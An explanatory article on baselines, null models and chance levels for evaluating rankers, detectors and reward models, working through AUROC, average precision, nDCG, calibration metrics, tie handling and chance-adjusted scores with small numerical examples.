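# Baselines and null models for comparing ranking, detection and reward models

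## What beating chance means for a scored output

Many machine-learning systems give each item a numerical score. A search ranker scores documents for relevance to a query. A detector scores texts or statements for the presence of something its operators want to find. A reward model scores a language model's answers to a prompt, and developers use it to pick answers or to train the language model further. Reward models are usually trained on choices that people or other AI systems made between pairs of answers. A score is useful only if it carries information about what it is meant to measure. A result such as "0.75 on the test set" isn't enough to establish that, because uninformative scores also receive some credit, and on some metrics they receive a lot.

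Evaluators deal with this by comparing the new system's result with that of a baseline, which can be any reference system. A null model is a baseline that produces scores or labels with a stated kind of information removed and everything else kept. A metric's chance level is its expected value under a stated null model. For rankings, the simplest null model is a random ranking, drawn uniformly from all possible orderings of the items.

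### Three small cases and their metrics

Suppose a search ranker orders five documents for one query and puts the only two relevant ones second and fourth. Precision at k is the share of the top k results that are relevant, so precision at 3 is 1/3. Reciprocal rank is one divided by the rank of the first relevant result, here 1/2. Average precision (AP) is the mean of the precision at each relevant document's rank. Precision is 1/2 at rank two and 2/4 at rank four, so AP is 0.50. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) adds up 1/log₂(r+1) for each relevant document, where r is its rank, and divides the total by the total for the best possible order, here 1.06/1.63, or 0.65. Where assessors grade relevance on a scale, the formula in Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* replaces the 1 in the numerator with 2^grade − 1.

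A ranker that scores an AP of 0.50 on five documents, two of them relevant, does worse than a randomly shuffled list does on average. The two relevant documents can occupy the five ranks in ten ways, and the mean AP over those ten is 0.59. The highest achievable score also needs checking, because it can fall well below 1. Stanford NLP points out that a perfect system reaches a precision at 20 of only 0.4 if the collection holds eight relevant documents.

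A detector of false statements might score six statements, two of which are false. The false statements are the positives, so the base rate, or prevalence, is 2/6. The detector gives the false statements 0.9 and 0.6 and the true ones 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged at every threshold. It equals the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, with ties counting half. The six statements form eight pairs of a false and a true statement, and the detector gets one pair wrong (0.6 against 0.8), so its AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting when language models will fail, notes that AUROC is convenient because 0.5 marks chance and 1 marks perfect separation whatever the ratio of positives to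 negatives.

The other metrics for this detector take its scores at face value, as probabilities that a statement is false.

- The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting a false statement as 1 and a true one as 0. Here it is 0.158, and lower is better.
- Log loss is the mean of the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to what turned out to be the case: 0.485 with natural logarithms. A single statement scored 0 that proves false makes it infinite.
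- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the scores into bins and averages the gap between mean score and observed frequency, weighting each bin by its size. With one cut at 0.5, the upper three statements have a mean score of 0.77 and a frequency of 0.67, the lower three have 0.20 and 0, and the ECE is 0.15.

Published Brier scores use two scales. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) uses Brier's original sum over all classes, which runs from 0 to 2 and, for a two-class problem, is twice the figure given here. A baseline copied from one paper into another can therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

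The reward model scores two answers to each of four prompts, and a person has marked the better answer in each pair. The preferred answers get 2.3, 0.4, 5.0 and 1.0, and the rejected ones get 1.1, −0.2, 4.9 and 1.7. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher score, which here is three out of four, or 0.75. If an evaluator pools all eight answers and computes an AUROC instead, every preferred answer is compared with every rejected one, including answers to other prompts, and the result falls to 9/16, or 0.56. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order within each prompt, so adding 10 to the scores of both answers to one prompt would not change it. The pooled AUROC also depends on how scores compare across prompts, and this model may not have been trained to put them on a common scale.

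### Baseline, null model and null hypothesis

A baseline can be as complex as last year's detector or as simple as a count of the words in each statement, and it need not be random. A null model is distinctive because the evaluator knows which information it lacks. A null hypothesis, unlike a baseline or a null model, is a claim, for instance that the detector's scores have no connection with which statements are false. The null model supplies the data one would expect if that claim were true.

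*Monte Carlo Null Models for Genomic Data* (Ferkingstad, Holden and Sandve, 2015) distinguishes the null model, which is the distribution of the resampled data, from the null distribution, which is the distribution of the test statistic computed on those data. The distinction applies directly here. With the six statements, the null model might assign the two "false" labels at random, which gives fifteen equally likely data sets. Their fifteen AUROC values form the null distribution. Two of these values are 0.875 or more, so an AUROC of 0.875 looks excellent but is weak evidence on six statements, because a detector with no information would do at least that well with probability 2/15, about 13%.

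It would also be wrong to conclude that the detector is worthless. Bausman (2018), in *Modeling*, a paper on method in ecology, traces a long-running confusion to this habit of treating the "null" as accepted until somebody rejects it. He distinguishes two uses of a reference model. Null modelling tests whether a process matters at all for a type of pattern, by checking whether a model without the process can also produce the pattern. Baseline modelling assumes that several processes contribute and measures how much each one adds. As an example of null modelling, he discusses the ratio of species to genera in a community, which ecologists had linked to competition between species of the same genus. A model that scattered individuals without regard to genus produced similar ratios, which undermined the evidence for competition but did not show that competition was absent. Evaluators of detectors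 face the same two tasks. The test against shuffled labels checks whether a detector's scores are related to the labels at all, while the margin over a word count measures how much the detector adds.

### What a null keeps and what it breaks

A null model holds certain elements of the data constant and lets others vary at random, according to a definition that Gotelli and McGill take from an earlier ecology textbook. *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (2016) recounts a famous case from 1979 about which species live together on which islands. Connor and Simberloff proposed assigning species to islands at random, which breaks the link between one species and another, while preserving exactly how many species each island has and how many islands each species occupies.

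The choice of null can determine whether a detector beats chance. Suppose a dataset has 100 statements about medicine, 80 of them false, and 100 about geography, 20 of them false. A detector that responds only to the topic scores every medical statement 1 and every geographical statement 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Shuffling the labels across all 200 statements gives a chance level of 0.5, which the detector beats by a wide margin. Shuffling them only within each topic gives an AUROC of exactly 0.80 every time, because the detector gives the same score to every statement on a topic, so it does not beat this null. Both shuffles are legitimate. The first tests whether the scores carry any information about falsehood, and the second tests whether they carry information beyond the topic. A claim that a detector beats chance is therefore incomplete unless the evaluator names the null.

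Two null models can also have the same chance level but different spreads around it. Ferkingstad and colleagues illustrate this by testing whether the first hundred tosses in a long series of coin tosses contain too many heads. The tosses can be permuted singly, or in blocks of two to preserve any correlation between neighbours. If the second toss of each block always copies the first, and the first hundred tosses contain 60 heads, single-toss permutation produces 60 or more heads about 3% of the time and block permutation about 10%. The expected number is 50 either way, but single-toss permutation treats fifty independent events as a hundred, which makes the result look rarer than it is. Test sets often contain similarly related items, such as several paraphrases of one statement or many answers to one prompt.

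They derive what they call the null complexity principle from cases like this: p-values tend to be larger when the null preserves more of the data's structure, so a null that is too simple produces false positives. There are exceptions. If neighbouring tosses were negatively correlated, the block shuffle would give the smaller p-value. A null can also preserve too much, and one that preserves every feature of the data returns the data itself and leaves nothing to test. Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, describe a random model that preserves too much as "not random enough" and one that preserves too little as "too random". They studied methods that sort items into groups, where the usual null fixes the number and sizes of the groups. They found that changing the null could change both which groupings looked most alike and how a method compared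 with a random baseline. The right amount of structure to preserve seems to depend on what the evaluator wants to claim, and no formula gives it.

### Ordinal and calibrated scores

The random ordering used as the reference so far is enough for many systems. A score is ordinal if only its order carries meaning. *LxCIM* (2025), which proposes a new metric for ordinal scores, describes the assumption behind all such metrics, which is that a higher score means the item is more likely to be positive, without indicating how likely. Raw rewards are ordinal in this sense, so a reward of 2.3 can't be read as a probability.

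Calibration is a stronger requirement. Among the items that receive a score s, a share s should be positive, so about 30% of the statements scored 0.3 should turn out to be false. One item isn't enough to confirm or refute this. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920, in which 15 forecasts gave a 40 to 49% chance of rain and rain followed 8 of them, or 53%. The forecaster's probabilities in that range were slightly too low, but 15 cases are too few to conclude much.

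Squaring every score of the false-statement detector changes its Brier score but not its AUROC. A score of 0.9 becomes 0.81, 0.6 becomes 0.36, and so on. For numbers between 0 and 1, squaring never changes which of two is larger, so all eight pairs come out as before and the AUROC stays at 0.875. The Brier score falls from 0.158 to 0.144. Squaring the scores again leaves the AUROC at 0.875 but raises the Brier score to 0.174. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that a strictly increasing transformation never changes the AUROC, which depends only on comparisons and ties between scores, while the Brier score can rise, fall or stay the same. A transformation that rounds different scores to the same value is not strictly increasing, and the ties it creates can change the AUROC. Strictly increasing transformations also leave nDCG unchanged. Prati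 and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, observe that a classifier reporting the tenth power of each probability gets the same ranking score as one reporting the probabilities themselves.

Squaring the detector's scores is harmless for someone who only reads the list from the top, but it matters when a decision depends on the score itself. If wrongly flagging a true statement is four times as bad as missing a false one, the best rule for calibrated scores is to flag statements that score 0.8 or higher. That rule flags two statements with the original scores and one with the squared scores, although the ranking is identical.

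This is also why the two kinds of score need different baselines. On the Brier score, random numbers between 0 and 1 are too weak a baseline for a probability forecast. They average 0.33 on any data set, while a constant forecast at the base rate, 1/3 for all six statements, gets a better score of 0.22 without using any information about individual statements. On AUROC, the same constant forecast ties every pair and gets 0.5, the same as the average for a random ranking.

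### The order of the questions

An evaluator can work through the following questions in order. The example answers are about a probe for "evaluation awareness", a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and tries to tell whether the model is being tested or in real use.

1. What would randomness score on this metric and this data set? For AUROC the answer is 0.5, and *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) checks it empirically with random control probes, which reach 0.517 where the trained probe reaches 0.816.
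2. Could the difference be luck? The same paper reports p < 0.0001, a figure that still depends on which items the test treats as interchangeable.
3. Does a trivial rule do as well? Classifiers based on prompt length and on the number of special characters reach 0.584 and 0.598. The probe clearly beats both, which rules out those two shortcuts, but the paper's conclusion that the probe has learned meaningful features goes further, since the test and real-use prompts may differ in other superficial ways. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), a study of alarms for language-model failures, takes a more systematic approach and groups its scorers by what they read: nothing at all, the length of the response, the emitted tokens, the model's confidence in those tokens, or its activations.
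4. Will anyone read the scores as probabilities? If so, the evaluator has to begin again with the Brier score or log loss and the base rate as the reference, because an AUROC of 0.816 is compatible with almost any degree of miscalibration.

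## Working out what a random ranking scores

You can usually work out a metric's chance level in a few lines of arithmetic from its definition, the number of items and the number of positives. The search ranker from the earlier example, which placed its two relevant documents second and fourth out of five, has an nDCG of 0.65 and a reciprocal rank of 0.50. Both scores are below the averages for a random ranking of the same documents, 0.72 and 0.64, although neither looks bad on its own. The ranker also scores below chance on average precision.

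### Adding up credit over the ranks

When N items, R of them positive, are ranked at random, each rank holds a positive with probability R/N. The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values even when the terms are dependent, as they are here because a positive at one rank leaves fewer for the others. For a metric that adds up credit over ranks, the evaluator can therefore multiply the credit available at each rank by R/N and add the results. Precision at 10 gives a credit of 1/10 for a positive at each of the top ten ranks, so its chance level is R/N.

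For nDCG, let D(k) be the sum of the discounts at the first k ranks, 1/log₂2 + 1/log₂3 + … + 1/log₂(k+1). A random ranking earns (R/N) × D(k) on average in its top k. The best possible order earns D(k), or D(R) if there are fewer than k positives. The chance level is the first amount divided by the second. *AssayBench* (De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on which language models predict the results of gene-perturbation experiments, derives the version for graded relevance, where the expected credit at every rank is the mean relevance of all the items. If a formula first turns grades into gains, as 2^grade − 1 does, the evaluator has to average the gains, not the grades. With ten documents of grade 3 and ninety of grade 0, the mean gain is 0.70, but the gain of the mean grade is 0.23.

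The table applies these steps, and a few others explained below it, to 100 items. One column is for ten positives and the other is for one, as in tasks where exactly one candidate answer is correct. H_N is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is 5.19 for N = 100.

| Metric | Chance level | 10 positives in 100 | 1 positive in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Precision at 10 | R/N | 0.10 | 0.01 |
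| nDCG at 10 | (R/N) × D(10) / D(min(10, R)) | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| nDCG, whole list | (R/N) × D(N) / D(R) | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AP, whole list | [H_N + (R−1)(N−H_N)/(N−1)] / N | 0.138 | 0.052 |
| AP at 10 | formula in the text | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| True-positive rate at a false-positive rate of at most 5% | (a+1)/(N−R+1), with a false positives allowed | 0.055 | 0.050 |
| F1 of "flag everything" | 2R/(N+R) | 0.18 | 0.02 |
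| Hits at 10 (at least one positive in the top 10) | 1 − C(N−R, 10)/C(N, 10) | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Mean rank of the positives | (N+1)/2 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Reciprocal rank of the first positive | sum over ranks | 0.26 | 0.052 |

For a list of 100 items with ten positives, a random ranking has an expected nDCG of 0.10 if the evaluator scores only the top ten, and 0.46 if the evaluator scores the whole list. The full-list score is higher because every positive counts, and the logarithmic discount reduces a positive's weight only slowly as its rank drops. Even the worst order, with all ten positives at the bottom, gets 0.33. A paper that reports "nDCG 0.5" without a cutoff may describe a system that ranks little better than chance.

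Detectors often have to work under a limit on false alarms, so evaluators report the true-positive rate (the share of positives caught) at a fixed false-positive rate. For a random ranking the two rates are roughly equal, but they can differ widely when there are few negatives. Ninety negatives divide the ranking into 91 gaps, and each positive is equally likely to fall into any of them. A limit of 5% allows four false positives, so the threshold can sit just above the fifth-ranked negative. The detector then catches the positives in the first five gaps, which on average are 5/91 of the total, or 5.5%. A limit of 0.1% allows no false positives, so the threshold sits just above the top-ranked negative and the chance level is 1/91, or 1.1%, eleven times the limit. An evaluator needs at least a thousand negatives to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

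F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the true-positive rate). If a detector flags m items at random, its expected F1 is 2mR/(N(m+R)). This increases with m, so the best rule that ignores the items is to flag all of them. Precision is then the base rate and recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.18 in the example. Flagging ten items at random gives 0.10. A detector that flags ten items and has an F1 of 0.15 therefore beats random flagging at the same rate but scores below flagging everything, which is usually the more relevant comparison.

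Hits at k, mean rank and reciprocal rank are the standard metrics for link prediction in knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples of an entity, a relation and another entity. The system receives a triple with one entity missing and ranks all the candidates for it. If exactly one of N candidates is correct, a random ranking is equally likely to place it at any rank from 1 to N. The expected score is therefore k/N for hits at k, (N+1)/2 for mean rank and H_N/N for reciprocal rank, where H_N is the Nth harmonic number. These values change a great deal when several candidates are correct and the metric counts only the highest-ranked one. With ten correct candidates among 100, about two-thirds of random rankings have at least one in the top ten.

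The N in all these formulas is the number of candidates the system ranked, which can be far smaller than the number of entities in the graph. Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, mention a benchmark with about 80 million entities that evaluates each prediction against only 1,001 candidates. A random ranking would score about 1% on hits at 10 on that benchmark, but only roughly one in eight million if it ranked all 80 million entities.

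### Average precision and the base rate

The chance level usually quoted for average precision is the base rate, R/N, which is wrong on small sets. Bestgen (2015) reconstructs the reasoning behind this figure in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*. A random ranking spreads the positives evenly, so its expected precision is R/N at every rank, the precision-recall curve is a flat line at that height, and the area under the line is R/N.

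The reasoning fails because AP averages precision only over ranks that hold a positive, and each of these positives counts towards the precision at its own rank. This is clearest at the first rank, where the expected precision is R/N. AP includes that rank only when the top item is positive, which makes the precision 1.

Bestgen demonstrates the error on a case the size of the search ranker's, five documents with two relevant ones, where the base rate is 0.40. The ten arrangements have these AP values:

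| Ranks of the two relevant documents | AP |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.83 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.58 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.45 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.42 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.37 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.33 |

The mean is 0.593. Measured against the base rate instead, the search ranker's AP of 0.50 would appear to beat chance by a quarter.

Listing every arrangement soon becomes impossible, since there are more than 17,000 billion for 100 documents with ten relevant. Bestgen's procedure instead calculates, for each relevant document in turn, the probability that it falls at each possible rank, which leaves 910 terms to add up in this example. His program took about two minutes for 10,000 documents of which 40% were relevant.

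A closed form makes even that unnecessary, and its derivation is short. Rank i holds a positive with probability R/N. If it does, the other R−1 positives are spread at random over the remaining N−1 ranks, and on average (i−1)(R−1)/(N−1) of them lie above rank i. The expected precision at rank i, given a positive there, is therefore [1 + (i−1)(R−1)/(N−1)]/i. Multiplying by R/N, adding over all the ranks and dividing by R gives

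E[AP] = [H_N + (R−1)(N−H_N)/(N−1)] / N.

For the five documents this is (2.283 + 2.717/4)/5, or 0.593 again. For 100 items with ten positives it is 0.138, more than a third above the base rate of 0.1.

The usual baseline, R/N, is lower than the exact value by (N−R)(H_N−1)/(N(N−1)). At a fixed base rate, this gap shrinks roughly in proportion to (ln N)/N, so it is about 48 times smaller for 10,000 items than for 100. Bestgen calculated the gap for many combinations of N and R and found it was always below 0.01 for collections of at least 600 documents. This matches the formula, which gives a gap of at most 0.00996 at N = 600. He recommends the exact value for small collections and calls the base rate an excellent approximation from 600 documents up.

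That advice seems too generous when positives are rare, because a gap of 0.01 is small only when the base rate is much larger. With six positives in 600 items, the base rate is 0.010 and the true chance level is 0.020. If the base rate were used as the chance level, a detector with an AP of 0.020 would seem to do twice as well as chance when it does no better. Many safety-relevant detectors look for rare events, and the exact formula needs only a harmonic number, so there is little reason to use the approximation.

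### Average precision with a cutoff

Recommender systems and search engines show only the top of their ranking, so their evaluators often compute AP over the first k ranks. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2026), in *Average precision at cutoff k under random rankings*, extend the closed form to this case and also derive the variance. If a user has R relevant items among N, the expected value is

E[AP@k] = R/(N × min(k, R)) × [(R−1)k/(N−1) + (N−R)H_k/(N−1)],

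and setting k = N gives back the formula for the whole list. With ten positives in 100 items and k = 10, it comes to 0.036. The cutoff has moved the chance level from above the base rate to well below it, because the metric still divides by ten although a random top ten contains only one positive on average. The base rate is the wrong baseline in both cases, but the errors point in opposite directions. On the whole list it makes a system look better than it is, and at this cutoff it makes the system look worse.

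The variance measures how far a single random ranking's score tends to fall from these averages. For the 100 items, the standard deviation is 0.054 over the whole list and 0.048 at k = 10. At k = 10 the standard deviation is larger than the mean, and the distribution is far from symmetrical because a third of random rankings have no positive in the top ten and score zero. For mean average precision (MAP), the average of AP over users or queries, the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of users or queries if they are independent. Over 50 queries like this one, it would be 0.0076 for the whole list.

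Manzhos and colleagues consider a second null model. The first fixes the number of relevant items and shuffles their positions, which suits a stored test set. In the second, each item shown to a user is relevant with probability p, independently of the others, which suits a live test where nobody knows in advance how many relevant items a user will see. With 50 items, 25 of them relevant, and a cutoff of 25, the two models give nearly the same mean score, 0.284 and 0.288, but the variance is 0.0074 under the first and 0.0123 under the second.

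In other rows of the comparison the means differ by much more. With two relevant items in 50 and a cutoff of 20, the first null gives 0.079 and the second 0.0085. Most of that gap arises because the first calculation divides by the smaller of k and R (here 2), while the second always divides by k (here 20). Both definitions are in use under the name AP@k, so an evaluator who takes the metric from a software library that uses one and the chance level from a paper that uses the other can be wrong by a factor of nine.

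### When most items are positive

AP's dependence on the base rate matters most when positives are common, because a random ranking then scores high enough to look successful. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on the answers of five vision-language models to 4,392 questions about endoscopic images. A separate model scored each answer against an expert-verified reference, and any answer with less than a perfect score counted as hallucinated. By this strict criterion, 76.5% of the answers from MedGemma-4B, one of the five models, were hallucinations.

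One of the detectors, SelfCheckGPT-NLI, samples further answers to the same question and checks whether they contradict the first. On MedGemma-4B, it had an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC, usually estimated by AP) of 77.1% and an AUROC of 50.1%. Both figures are at chance. The chance level of AUPRC here is the base rate, since the small-sample correction is negligible with thousands of items. RadFlag, which also looks for inconsistency between samples, had an AUPRC of 73.1% and an AUROC of 37.0%, so it tended to score hallucinated answers lower than correct ones.

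An AUROC that far below 0.5 suggests that the score is informative but related to the label in the opposite direction from the one its designers assumed. Lawal and colleagues describe a possible cause. A model can consistently repeat the same false answer, which a detector that looks for inconsistency then treats as safe. For example, one model named the colon in eight of ten samples for an image of the cecum.

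Comparing AUPRC between models is even riskier. On another model, Lingshu-32B, a detector that averages the uncertainty over the words of an answer had an AUPRC of 74.8%, close to RadFlag's 73.1% on MedGemma-4B. But only 44.1% of Lingshu-32B's answers were hallucinated, so that detector is about 31 points above chance, while RadFlag is about 3 points below chance on MedGemma-4B. Lawal and colleagues therefore use AUROC as their main metric and treat AUPRC as comparable only between detectors for the same model. F1 would have the same weakness, since flagging every MedGemma-4B answer as a hallucination gives an F1 of 0.87.

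The base rate depends on how the evaluator separates positives from negatives. A rule that counted fewer answers as hallucinations would have lowered every AUPRC chance level in the benchmark, even with the same answers and detectors.

### Ties

All the formulas so far assume that no two items have the same score. Many systems do produce ties, perhaps because they grade on a five-point scale, round their scores, or set negative numbers to zero in their last step. The evaluation code then has to break these ties, and how it does so can affect the result more than anything the system has learned.

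If a scorer gives 100 candidates the same score and only one of them is correct, its measured ranking performance depends entirely on the rule for ties.

| Rule for tied candidates | Rank of the correct one | Reciprocal rank | Hits at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct candidate first | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct candidate last | 100 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Average of the tied ranks | 50.5 | 0.020 | 0.00 |
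| Random order | 1 to 100 | 0.052 on average | 0.10 on average |

Under the first rule, a system with no information gets a perfect score. The rule is easy to adopt by accident. Code applies it by computing the rank as one plus the number of candidates with a strictly higher score, or by putting the correct candidate at the head of the list and then sorting with a routine that leaves tied items in their original order. Hoyt and colleagues describe the standard procedure in link prediction as sorting the candidates by score and taking each one's position in the sorted list as its rank. Under this definition, the order of tied candidates depends on the sorting routine and the order of the input.

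Tie-breaking matters even when the scores aren't all equal. Suppose a system gives the same high score to 20 random candidates and the same low score to the other 80. If ties go to the correct candidate, it ranks first with probability 0.2 and twenty-first otherwise. Hits at 10 is then 0.20, twice the chance level, and the expected reciprocal rank is 0.24 instead of 0.052. This tie rule gives better results to coarser scores, which is the reverse of what an evaluation should do.

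Averaging the tied ranks is neutral for the mean rank but not for the other metrics. Under this rule, the constant scorer gets a reciprocal rank of 0.020, less than half that of a random ranking, because the reciprocal of an average is smaller than the average of the reciprocals. Breaking ties at random gives a constant scorer exactly the chance level on every metric. AUROC's half credit for a tied pair has the same effect without drawing random numbers.

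AP depends on how the software handles ties. Some software moves the threshold past a whole group of tied items at once, so a constant scorer has only one threshold, at which precision is R/N and recall is 1. Its AP is then the base rate, which is 0.10 for the 100 items with ten positives. If the software breaks the ties at random, the expected AP is 0.138. Both values are defensible for an uninformative scorer, so the evaluator has to find out which one the code produces before choosing the baseline. A quick check for any metric is to compute the result twice, once with ties resolved in favor of the positives and once against them. If the two results agree, ties don't matter. If they differ by more than the claimed improvement, the improvement may come from the tie rule.

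### Rescaling by chance

Since chance levels differ so much between metrics and data sets, several authors have proposed building them into the metric. The usual formula is

adjusted M = (M − E[M]) / (max M − E[M]),

where E[M] is the chance level and max M the best achievable value. Chance becomes 0 and perfection 1. AUROC turns into twice its value minus one, so the false-statement detector with an AUROC of 0.875 has an adjusted value of 0.75. Cohen's kappa for agreement between raters and the skill scores for probability forecasts have the same form. For mean rank, where lower is better, the best value of 1 takes the place of the maximum, and a mean rank of 20 among 100 candidates becomes 0.62.

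Hoyt and colleagues apply the formula to link prediction, where the size of the graph strongly affects the raw metrics. They evaluated four models on four data sets with between 14 and 40,559 entities. On the smallest, Nations, a random ranking of all 14 entities puts the correct one in the top ten 71% of the time and has an average reciprocal rank of 0.23. On the largest, WN18-RR, both figures are below 0.001. Raw mean reciprocal rank tended to fall as the data sets grew, and the adjustment removed this trend except on Nations, where the adjusted values were somewhat erratic. The adjustment also reversed some comparisons. For example, the model TuckER had a higher raw score on Nations than on WN18-RR but a lower adjusted one.

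They also propose a z-score, which divides the distance from chance by the standard deviation under random rankings. The z-score can be high even when the adjusted value is low. Suppose a ranker has a MAP of 0.16 over 50 queries, each with ten relevant documents in a hundred. Its adjusted value is (0.160 − 0.138)/0.862, or 0.025, which is 2.5% of the way from chance to a perfect score. Its z-score is 0.022/0.0076, or 2.9, so its lead over chance is unlikely to be luck. With 5,000 such queries and the same MAP, the adjusted value would stay at 0.025 while the z-score rose to about 29.

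Hoyt and colleagues argue that z-scores allow direct comparison between data sets. This is true for comparing how strongly each result rules out chance. In the case study, the high raw scores on the two small data sets were less significant than the lower scores on the two large ones. But z-scores can't show which data set a model handles better, because they also depend on the number of test items.

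An evaluator who wants to reuse this framework should derive the constants again. The paper's appendix gives the expected reciprocal rank as ln N/(N−1), which assumes that ranks can take any value between 1 and N. Ranks are whole numbers, so the correct value is H_N/N. The difference is small on large graphs but not on small ones. For 100 candidates, the appendix formula gives 0.047 and the correct one 0.052; for the 14 entities in Nations, the values are 0.20 and 0.23. The printed variance of the reciprocal rank, 1/N − ln N/(N−1), is negative for 100 candidates, which is impossible. The correct variance for one prediction is (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/N²)/N − (H_N/N)², or 0.0137 for 100 candidates. For an average over n independent predictions, the variance is this value divided by n. These errors are in the printed derivations and may not affect the accompanying software.

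### Adjusting each query or the average

With many queries, the evaluator can adjust each query's score and then average, or average first and adjust once. The order can change which system scores higher. Suppose the chance level is 0.10 on one query and 0.90 on another. System A scores 0.50 and 0.90, and system B scores 0.40 and 0.95.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the raw scores | 0.70 | 0.675 |
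| Mean adjusted once, with a mean chance level of 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Mean of the scores adjusted query by query | 0.22 | 0.42 |

Adjusting the mean never changes the order of two systems on the same data, because it subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same number. Hoyt and colleagues point out that anyone can apply this correction to published results without access to the predictions. Adjusting each query separately gives the most weight to queries where a random ranking already scores close to the maximum. System B wins under this adjustment because it closed half of the small gap between chance and the maximum on the second query.

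Feng and Karmaker (2023), in *Joint upper & expected value normalization for evaluation of retrieval systems*, argue for correcting scores query by query when systems re-order a list that an earlier filter has cleaned. Most documents on such a list are relevant, so even a random ranking scores high, and the raw average mixes these easy queries with hard ones. They compared eight ranking methods on two public collections, one with about 30,000 queries and the other with 1,700, and corrected nDCG and MAP by the score a random ranking would get on each query. The correction made some differences between methods lose statistical significance and others gain it. The corrected metrics separated the methods better, raising discriminatory power by 23% on the first collection and 19% on the second. The corrected MAP also gave contradictory results less often, by 28% between data sets and 26% between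 sets of queries within one data set.

These results show that the correction matters for conclusions about real systems. They don't settle which version is right, because a metric can separate systems consistently and still weight queries in a way no user would want. For measuring how well a system serves its users, averaging the raw scores and adjusting the mean once seems easier to defend. Adjusting each query separately is suited to measuring how much a system has learned, since it accounts for the score a random ranking of each list would get.

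### What the adjusted value still depends on

When a random ranking already scores close to 1, the adjusted score can be mostly noise. For a list of ten documents, nine of them relevant, the expected AP of a random ranking is 0.921, which is only 0.079 below a perfect score. Moving the one irrelevant document from last place to first lowers the AP from 1 to 0.786, but it lowers the adjusted score, which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect ranking, from 1 to −1.73. In a query-by-query average, this list could outweigh several others. Evaluators can reduce this effect by adjusting the overall mean instead, or by leaving out queries where chance is too close to a perfect score, provided that they set the limit before they see the results.

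AssayBench shows how much the zero point depends on the null model. Its 1,920 entries are built from CRISPR screens, experiments that perturb thousands of genes and record which ones change some property of the cells. A language model reads a description of the experiment and lists the 100 genes it predicts will matter most, out of an average of 13,826. De Brouwer and colleagues score the list with nDCG at 100, adjusted by the expected nDCG of a random permutation of the genes in that screen. The best single model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scores 0.157 on the test set.

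A rule that ranks genes by how often they mattered in earlier experiments of the same broad type, ignoring the rest of the description, scores 0.133. If this rule replaced the random permutation as the zero point, Gemini 3 Pro's adjusted score would fall from 0.157 to roughly 0.03. On precision at 100, the two are practically level, at 0.223 and 0.220. Both of the model's adjusted scores are correct. They measure how much better it does than a random ranking (0.157) and than a ranking by gene popularity (roughly 0.03).

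The random null in AssayBench differs slightly from random guessing by a language model because it permutes only genes that the experiment tested. A language model sometimes names other genes, and the benchmark deletes those from the top 100 without moving up replacements. A model that guessed at random from all human genes would therefore average slightly below zero.

The main text of AssayBench allows negative values for lists that are worse than random, but the formula in its appendix replaces them with zero. This clipping raises the average score of a system that has learned nothing, because it removes the negative scores that would offset the positive ones. For precision at 10 with ten positives in 100 items, the adjusted value of a random ranking averages 0 before clipping and 0.037 after. The weakest language model in AssayBench scores 0.028, so if the published figures are clipped,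 we can't tell from that score alone whether the model is better than chance. Averaging the unclipped values avoids this bias.

Adjustment removes the credit that a random ranking would earn but leaves every other source of difficulty in place. Data sets therefore still differ in difficulty, although people often read adjusted scores as if they didn't. In AssayBench, adjusted scores remain highest for experiments on cell survival, where the same essential genes keep turning up. They are also higher for experiments with many citations, possibly because the results appeared in the language models' training data. A low adjusted score can thus come from a weak model, an unusual experiment or a rarely cited one.

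An adjusted score of 1 may be out of reach, because a model would have to predict the noise in the measurements to get it. When De Brouwer and colleagues used the results of one experiment to predict a repetition of it, the prediction scored only about twice as much as Gemini 3 Pro. Another reference, the most similar earlier experiment chosen with hindsight, scored 0.29. A score of 0.157 is therefore a larger part of what is achievable than it appears.

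### When to simulate

A formula is exact and instant, and it is the better choice when the metric is standard, the ranking is uniformly random and the scores have no ties. If any of these conditions fails, simulation is the better choice. Hoyt and colleagues, for instance, estimate the chance level numerically for metrics such as the geometric mean of the ranks, for which they had no closed form. Simulation also suits nulls that shuffle only within topics or prompts, and metrics that search for the best threshold on the test set, such as the highest F1 over all thresholds. For metrics that search for a threshold, every simulated ranking has to go through the same search, or the chance level will be too low.

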